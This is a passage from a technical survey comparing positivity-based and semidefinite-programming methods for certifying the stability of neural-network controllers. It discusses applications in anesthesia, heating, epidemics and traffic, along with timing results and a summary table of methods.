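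This guarantee differs in kind from the interval certificate, because the proof uses quadratic Lyapunov functions and relies on positivity only through the plant's structure and the cutoff. A sector bound for a fixed network without memory doesn't apply either, since this controller uses past data and changes its weights. An engineer could still certify it by projecting its output, as in the sector designs above, so that the dose stays within $0.15\,|\text{BIS} - 50|$ of $u^*$, assuming normal cardiac output. But $u^*$ differs between patients and is what the network is meant to find, and projecting around a wrong value leaves a steady error.

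The 2004 paper tests the controller only in simulation. During a 40-minute run, the simulated patient's sensitivity changes at 15 minutes and changes back at 30. Clinical tests followed at the Northeast Georgia Medical Center. In *Neuroadaptive Output Feedback Control for Automated Anesthesia with Noisy EEG Measurements*, Haddad, Volyanskyy and Bailey report seven clinical trials of the neural controller and eleven of an adaptive controller without a neural network. The adaptive controller comes from the same line of work as Haddad, Hayakawa and Bailey (2006). Haddad, Volyanskyy and Bailey describe the regulation of unconsciousness as excellent and the drug delivery as safe and effective.

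Haddad and Bailey call the neural trials preliminary in *Closed-loop control for intensive care unit sedation* (2009), and there were too few to establish a low failure rate. If each of the seven trials was one patient and all succeeded, a failure rate of up to 35% would still be consistent with the result at 95% confidence.

Absalom, Sutcliffe and Kenny also tested a PID controller on ten patients. In *Closed loop Control of Anesthesia* they report adequate anesthesia in nine, but the BIS oscillated around its target in three. Feedback from the effect site and integral action both introduce negative off-diagonal entries, which make such oscillation possible. Struys and colleagues obtained very good control with a partly adaptive design, but Haddad and Bailey point out that the patients in that study also received a high fixed dose of an opioid, which blunted the response to surgery and made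 control easier.

Haddad and Bailey argue that stability proofs reduce the risk of unstable cases and give regulators something to review. They also note that the early proofs left out noise, which can shift the brain-wave signal by 10% to 20%, and the drift that may occur when an adaptive controller keeps learning while the pump is at its limit. In 2008, Haddad, Volyanskyy and Bailey added a filter to the design and proved that the error stays within a band when the noise is bounded. Volyanskyy, Haddad and Bailey, in *Neuroadaptive Output Feedback Control for Nonlinear Nonnegative Dynamical Systems*, add limits on the infusion rate and the total dose.

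Recent work still relies heavily on simulation. Raymond and colleagues tested their controller on 1,000 virtual patients, and it tracked the target more accurately in steady state than a benchmark did. Their controller solves an optimization problem at every step instead of using a neural network. *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* (2026) describes existing infusion pumps that use compartment models to compute the dose from a target concentration and the patient's characteristics. These pumps do not measure the drug's effect, so there is no feedback loop to certify.

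### Heating, epidemics and road traffic

No learned controller deployed in anesthesia or the three areas below appears to have an interval certificate of the kind described here. In those three areas, the theory shows which loops could qualify for one, but no learned controller seems to have been certified even in simulation.

**Building heating.** Let $\theta_i$ be the temperature of room $i$ above the outdoor temperature. Heat flows from warmer to cooler rooms, so

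$$\theta_i' = -l_i\theta_i + \sum_{j \ne i} h_{ij}(\theta_j - \theta_i) + u_i,$$

with nonnegative rates $l_i$ for losses to the outside and $h_{ij}$ for exchange between rooms. The matrix is Metzler, and row $i$ sums to $-l_i$. The states themselves can become negative on a warm day, when a room is cooler than the air outside. Absolute temperatures in kelvin are always positive, but the outdoor temperature then acts as a large constant inflow. Either way the target is a nonzero set point, so the certificate has to cover deviations of both signs.

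A radiator can only add heat, just as the pump can only add drug. If the thermostat is in the heated room, feedback changes only a diagonal entry. If the thermostat is in the next room, the feedback gain $k$ changes the off-diagonal entry $h$ to $h - k$. For two rooms with $l = 0.1$ and $h = 0.5$ per hour, the loop stays positive up to $k = 0.5$, and the majorant test passes up to $k = 1.22$. Heat exchange between the rooms provides a margin that the effect site lacks.

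**Epidemics.** The states are the numbers of infected people in different groups, which are never negative. People in one group infect those in another, so the off-diagonal entries are nonnegative. The spread slows as infections use up the healthy population, so the linear model for a small outbreak also bounds larger ones from above. Unlike the drug and heating models, this plant is unstable when each case causes more than one new case on average. The controller must then stabilize it, as in the running example.

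Treatment or isolation can only remove infected people. If it acts on each group in proportion to that group's own cases, it lowers only the diagonal entries, so the system stays positive. But its capacity is limited, so the sector bound holds only locally. Suppose cases grow by 10% per day without treatment, and the health service can treat 30% of cases per day, up to a maximum of three people. Above ten cases the gain is $3/x$, which falls to the growth rate of 0.1 at 30 cases, so outbreaks smaller than 30 die out and larger ones grow.

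Some traffic models, including the kinetic models cited in *Linear Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Compartmental Systems* (2023), treat each stretch of road as a compartment holding a nonnegative number of cars. On a single road, a jam slows the cars leaving the stretch behind it, so more cars ahead mean more cars behind. This effect has the sign that a Metzler matrix requires. At a fork, it can have the opposite sign. If drivers for both branches wait in one lane, a jam on one branch also blocks cars bound for the other, which reduces the other branch's inflow.

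Traffic lights at motorway entrances hold cars in a queue on the ramp, so the model needs the queue as another compartment. Releasing cars subtracts from the queue and adds to the road, which gives the same input column, $(-1, 1)$, as the pump between two tanks. If the controller releases fewer cars as the motorway fills, the queue grows faster when there are more cars on the road, so this off-diagonal entry again has the right sign. But the controller also lowers the inflow to the road, and if the sensor is downstream of the stretch the ramp feeds, this adds a negative off-diagonal entry.

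## Speed and conservatism compared with semidefinite methods

The positivity certificate needs only a few linear inequalities, but it applies only to loops that meet its sign conditions. The main alternative, which has no such conditions, describes each neuron by a quadratic inequality and uses semidefinite programming to search for a quadratic Lyapunov function. Semidefinite programming is optimisation under constraints called linear matrix inequalities, which require symmetric matrices to be positive or negative semidefinite.

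### Quadratic constraints on each neuron

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, developed the method for discrete-time loops. If a neuron has input $v$ and output $w$, and the ratio $w/v$ lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then

$$(w - \alpha v)(\beta v - w) \ge 0,$$

because the two factors never have opposite signs. For the hyperbolic tangent on $-1 \le v \le 1$, $\alpha = 0.76$ and $\beta = 1$ work.

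Take the unstable plant $x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k)$ with the one-neuron controller $u = -0.5\tanh(x)$, and try $V = x^2$. Writing $w$ for the neuron's output, $V$ changes in one step by

$$(1.1x - 0.5w)^2 - x^2 = 0.21x^2 - 1.1xw + 0.25w^2.$$

This is positive for some pairs $(x, w)$, such as $w = 0$, but the neuron never produces those pairs. To exclude them, we add the neuron's constraint with a multiplier of 0.6:

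$$0.21x^2 - 1.1xw + 0.25w^2 + 0.6(w - 0.76x)(x - w) = -0.246x^2 - 0.044xw - 0.35w^2.$$

The right-hand side is negative unless $x$ and $w$ are both zero. The added term is never negative for the actual neuron, so $V$ decreases whenever $|x| \le 1$.

For a larger network, Yin and colleagues give every neuron its own multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and replace $x^2$ by $x^\top P x$. The program solves for $P$ and all the $\lambda_i$ together. Further matrix inequalities keep the first layer's inputs in the assumed range for every state in the ellipsoid $x^\top P x \le 1$. The ellipsoid then lies inside the region of attraction. The constraints can be centered on any equilibrium, so the network can have biases.

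With $n$ states and $N$ neurons, the semidefinite program has $n(n+1)/2 + N$ unknowns, and its main matrix has $n + N$ rows. The positivity test uses the network only to compute the sector, so the number of unknowns in the test does not depend on $N$.

Yin and colleagues use integral quadratic constraints (IQCs) to handle time delays and unmodelled dynamics. The input and output of the uncertain part go through a linear filter, and the IQC requires a quadratic expression in the filter's output, summed over time, to stay nonnegative. IQCs can also relate a neuron's values at consecutive time steps, which tightens the description of the activation function. The filter's states are added to the plant's, so $P$ grows with every filter.

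### Intervals: every vertex, or a cheaper relaxation

Zhang and Xu extend the method to discrete-time plants with intervals on both $A$ and $B$. The inequality of Yin and colleagues contains products such as $A^\top P A$, so Zhang and Xu first rewrite it in an equivalent form that is linear in $A$ and $B$. If the rewritten inequality holds at every vertex with the same $P$ and the same multipliers, it holds throughout the interval, because a weighted average of negative definite matrices is negative definite. With $n$ states and $m$ inputs, there can be $2^{n(n+m)}$ vertices.

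To avoid listing them, Zhang and Xu bound the effect of each uncertain entry. If an entry's error $f$ is at most $r$ in size, then for any $\gamma > 0$

$$2fab \;\le\; \gamma r^2a^2 + \frac{b^2}{\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side no longer contains $f$, so a single set of inequalities covers the whole interval. This relaxation has three versions. LMI-I has a separate $\gamma$ for each pair of indices, LMI-II replaces these numbers with two diagonal matrices, and LMI-III adds an auxiliary matrix that separates the nominal plant from the uncertainty. All three provably have a solution in exactly the same cases, so LMI-II, which has the fewest unknowns, is usually the best choice.

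One test plant is an inverted pendulum whose length lies between 0.49 and 0.51 meters. The controller has two layers of 32 neurons. The three relaxations took 1.886, 0.537 and 4.301 seconds, and the vertex test took 2.991 seconds. The certified regions had areas of 1.560 and 1.561. The length affects three entries of the continuous-time model. The interval bounds let these entries vary independently, so the certificate also covers combinations that no real pendulum has.

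The other plant is a chain of carts joined by springs and dampers, with each stiffness and damping coefficient uncertain by 5%. Each cart adds two states. The running times in seconds were as follows.

| Carts | Every vertex | LMI-I | LMI-II | LMI-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.098 | 0.152 |
| 2 | 2.153 | 0.369 | 0.142 | 0.409 |
| 3 | 673.4 | 2.692 | 0.169 | 3.523 |
| 4 | over 3 hours | 6.332 | 0.320 | 7.005 |

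With four carts and 32 neurons, LMI-II has 124 unknowns, LMI-I has 452, and LMI-III has 1,628. With three carts, the relaxations reduce the certified volume only slightly, from 2,051 with the vertex test to 2,036.

These tests do not require the system to be positive. Neither plant could have passed the positivity test in its own coordinates, because position states put a zero on the diagonal for any controller.

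### What each method can certify

If a loop with one input and one output passes the positivity test, and the sector bound also holds at negative outputs, then a quadratic Lyapunov function exists too. The diagonal test supplies it. In the running example,

$$V = 11x_1^2 + 9x_2^2 + 10x_3^2$$

falls for every plant in the interval and every gain between $-3$ and $-2.44$, whatever the signs of the states.

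For a known plant, a semidefinite program can also find such a function. When a single quadratic constraint describes the whole controller, the S-lemma guarantees that a suitable multiplier exists whenever $V$ falls for every controller value that the constraint allows. In this case the positivity test is faster, but a semidefinite test with the same sector can prove everything it proves. With a separate constraint for each neuron, suitable multipliers may not exist even when $V$ falls for every allowed value.

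Quadratic functions can also certify loops that fail the sign conditions. In the running example, the sum of squared states decreases for any network with gains between $-20$ and $-5$, a range where even the majorant test fails.

Using a quadratic constraint for each neuron also preserves information that the sector recursion loses. The recursion bounds the gain on each output separately, so for $\tanh(y_1 - y_2)$ it allows a gain of 1 on $y_1$ together with 0 on $y_2$. The quadratic constraint applies to the input $y_1 - y_2$ itself, so the two gains always have equal size and opposite signs.

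Positive-systems methods have the advantage, however, when a controller works only at nonnegative states, like the earlier controller with a single ReLU neuron. Any ellipsoid around zero also contains negative states, from which that loop diverges, so no ellipsoidal certificate exists.

Certified regions are hard to compare for the same reason. In the running example, the output stays within 4.5 of zero on the ellipsoid $V \le 67$. If the network is an odd function, the whole ellipsoid, with a volume of about 73, is safe. Only 9.1 of that volume lies at nonnegative states, where the weighted-sum bound $10x_1 + 9x_2 + 9x_3 \le 40.5$ certifies a volume of 13.7. Optimizing $P$ might enlarge the ellipsoid.

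### Three timed comparisons

Montazeri Hedesh and Siami ran their test and the semidefinite method of Yin and colleagues in MATLAB on a two-state plant with a network of 10, 10 and 1 neurons per layer. Their test took $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ seconds and the semidefinite method took 0.68 seconds, about 27,000 times as long. With a deeper network, their test took $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$ seconds, but they report no time for the semidefinite method. The plant was already positive and stable without control, as their symmetric bound requires, so the comparison does not cover the harder task of certifying a controller that stabilizes an unstable plant.

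Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues compared the methods on an unstable plant, again with two states. The local sector test took $5 \times 10^{-4}$ seconds, while the IQC method took 1.03 seconds, about 2,000 times as long. They also report that the sector test certified a larger region, but that region contains only nonnegative initial states, while the IQC ellipse also includes states with negative entries. The size of the ellipse depends on the range assumed for the first layer's inputs, so a different choice could change the result.

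Their own quadratic method, whose still larger region rests on sampled checks, took 5.45 seconds, five times as long as the IQC method.

In October 2025, Montazeri and Siami compared the positivity test with an IQC baseline on the three-state interval plant of the running example, with delays. They adapted the IQC method to intervals and delays themselves. With a time step of 0.1 seconds and a delay of 0.7 seconds, the baseline could not certify the loop, while the positivity test took $5.3 \times 10^{-5}$ seconds. With a step of 0.01 seconds and a delay of 0.07 seconds, the baseline succeeded in 2.22 seconds and the positivity test took $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$ seconds. The ratio is about 40,000, less than the factor of up to $10^5$ that they state. Both delays are seven time steps long, so both semidefinite programs are the same size, and the comparison does not measure how running time grows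 with the delay.

The baseline probably failed at the longer step because of how it combines its constraints, not because quadratic functions are too weak. If we sample the plant with the Euler formula, the loop is still positive, and the rows of its upper matrix sum to 0.968. Since this is below 1, the loop is stable for every delay. Treating the seven past states as extra states gives a larger positive system, and the diagonal test gives a quadratic Lyapunov function for it.

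The baseline's printed inequality also contains an error, because it has no solution for any delay. It represents a delay of $d$ steps by the signal $r(k) = q(k) - p(k-d)$, where $p$ enters the delay and $q$ leaves it, so $r$ is always zero in the real loop. The inequality adds $|r|^2$ to the change in the Lyapunov function and requires the total to be negative for all values of the variables, but the total is positive when only $q$ is nonzero. Subtracting a large multiple of $|r|^2$ would be valid and could work, so the code that ran for 2.22 seconds presumably solved a different inequality from the printed one.

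Zhang and Xu's times suggest that the baselines were not especially fast. LMI-II certified an interval plant with eight states and 32 neurons in 0.320 seconds, while the other groups' semidefinite tests took 0.68 and 1.03 seconds on two-state plants without intervals. The exact ratios are not reliable because the computers and implementations differ. A gap of several thousandfold is still plausible on small positive plants, where the positivity test consists of a few matrix products and sign checks.

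The speed gap matters little to an engineer certifying one finished controller, who can easily wait a second. It matters more during training, where 10,000 checks would take about a quarter of a second with the 2024 positivity test and almost two hours with the semidefinite method.

### Scaling in theory and in measurements

In theory, the positivity test scales much better than semidefinite methods. At each iteration, a general-purpose semidefinite solver that exploits no structure solves a linear system with one equation per unknown. For 1,000 states, the positivity test has 1,000 unknowns, while the semidefinite test has 500,500 in the symmetric matrix $P$ alone, and storing the solver's linear system takes about 2 terabytes.

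Delays widen the difference because they enlarge the semidefinite problem but leave the positivity inequalities unchanged. In Montazeri and Siami's baseline, each time step of delay adds four filter states for the three-state plant. At a step of 0.01 seconds, the 16-second delay in their simulations would need 6,400 filter states and a $P$ with about 20 million unknowns.

Semidefinite methods can get part of this advantage too. For a positive loop, they can restrict $P$ to a diagonal matrix, which leaves only $n$ unknowns in $P$. By the diagonal test, the restricted set still includes a suitable Lyapunov function. The advantage therefore comes mainly from the sign structure of the loop, and less from using linear instead of semidefinite programming.

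There is much less measured evidence. The three comparisons use plants with two or three states, and no published test appears to time the neural-network certificate on a large positive network. The largest plant timed in these papers is the eight-state chain of carts, which is not positive. The embedding methods have been run on platoons with 200 states, but they predict motion over a short time and do not prove stability.

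A recent example shows what a large test could look like. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) studies rings of up to eight units that follow

$$x_i' = \sin(x_i - x_{i+1}) + u_i.$$

The learned functions certify larger regions than a linear-quadratic baseline at every size tested, but the paper describes formal verification in high dimensions as an open challenge. For some controllers, the row test settles this ring at any size. Suppose each unit has its own network $\Phi$ with $\Phi(x)/x \le -k$ on both sides of zero. Since $|\sin(a-b)| \le |a| + |b|$,

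$$\frac{d}{dt}|x_i| \;\le\; (1-k)|x_i| + |x_{i+1}|.$$

Every row of the bounding matrix sums to $2 - k$, so the ring converges for any number of units if $k > 2$. A learned Lyapunov function may also cover controllers with weaker or less regular gains, so this row-sum test does not replace it.

### Newer work without positivity

Recent papers extend the rival methods to problems that positivity handles poorly or not at all. *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Coulson and Xu, 2026) certifies a known network on a plant known only from recorded states and inputs. When the data are noisy, it proves stability for every plant consistent with the measurements and a stated noise bound. Miller and colleagues do something similar with linear programs, but they design a linear gain for a positive loop, whereas Zhang and colleagues analyse a given neural controller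 without sign conditions.

With noiseless data, their matrix inequality is no larger than the one for a known plant, and $n + m$ time steps can be enough. But the recorded inputs must vary independently of the states. Near the equilibrium a smooth network is almost linear, so $u \approx Kx$ and it is hard to separate the effect of the input from that of the state in the data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that closed-loop data may not be rich enough.

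*Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) derives matrix inequalities under which the trajectories of a Lur'e system approach each other, in continuous and discrete time. Its applications include integral control, where the minus sign in the integrator rules out a positivity certificate. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) describes the loop by polynomial equations and inequalities, which can be more precise than a sector. For example, $w \ge 0$, $w \ge v$ and $w(w - v) = 0$ exactly describe a ReLU neuron with input $v$ and output $w$. The paper notes that deciding stability is still NP-hard in general, even with one neuron.

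The table compares the assumptions, computations and guarantees of the main methods.

| Method | Assumes | Solves | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positivity, global sector (Montazeri Hedesh and Siami) | Nonnegative $B$ and $C$, no biases, a plant already positive and stable | A product of absolute weights and sign and stability tests on two matrices | Exponential decay from every nonnegative start |
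| Positivity, local sector and interval plant (Montazeri and Siami) | Nonnegative $B$ and $C$, a Metzler lower matrix, a Hurwitz upper matrix | $n$ linear inequalities in $n$ weights | Decay for every plant in the interval, from nonnegative starts that keep the outputs in range; with stricter sign conditions, for every delay common to plant and controller |
| Metzler majorant | Closed-loop intervals with a Hurwitz majorant | $n$ linear inequalities in $n$ weights | Decay from starts of either sign, for every plant in the interval |
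| Quadratic constraints (Yin and colleagues) | A known linear plant and a local sector for each neuron; IQCs for other uncertainty | A semidefinite program for $P$ and one multiplier per neuron | Convergence from an ellipsoid around the equilibrium |
| Vertex inequalities (Zhang and Xu) | Intervals on $A$ and $B$, a local sector for each neuron | Up to $2^{n(n+m)}$ matrix inequalities with a shared $P$ | Convergence from an ellipsoid, for every plant in the interval |
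| Relaxed inequalities (Zhang and Xu) | The same as the vertex test | A semidefinite program without vertices | The same kind of guarantee, with a slightly smaller ellipsoid in the tests |
| Data-driven inequalities (Zhang and colleagues) | Sufficiently rich data, a noise bound, a known network | A semidefinite program built from the data | Local stability for every plant consistent with the data |
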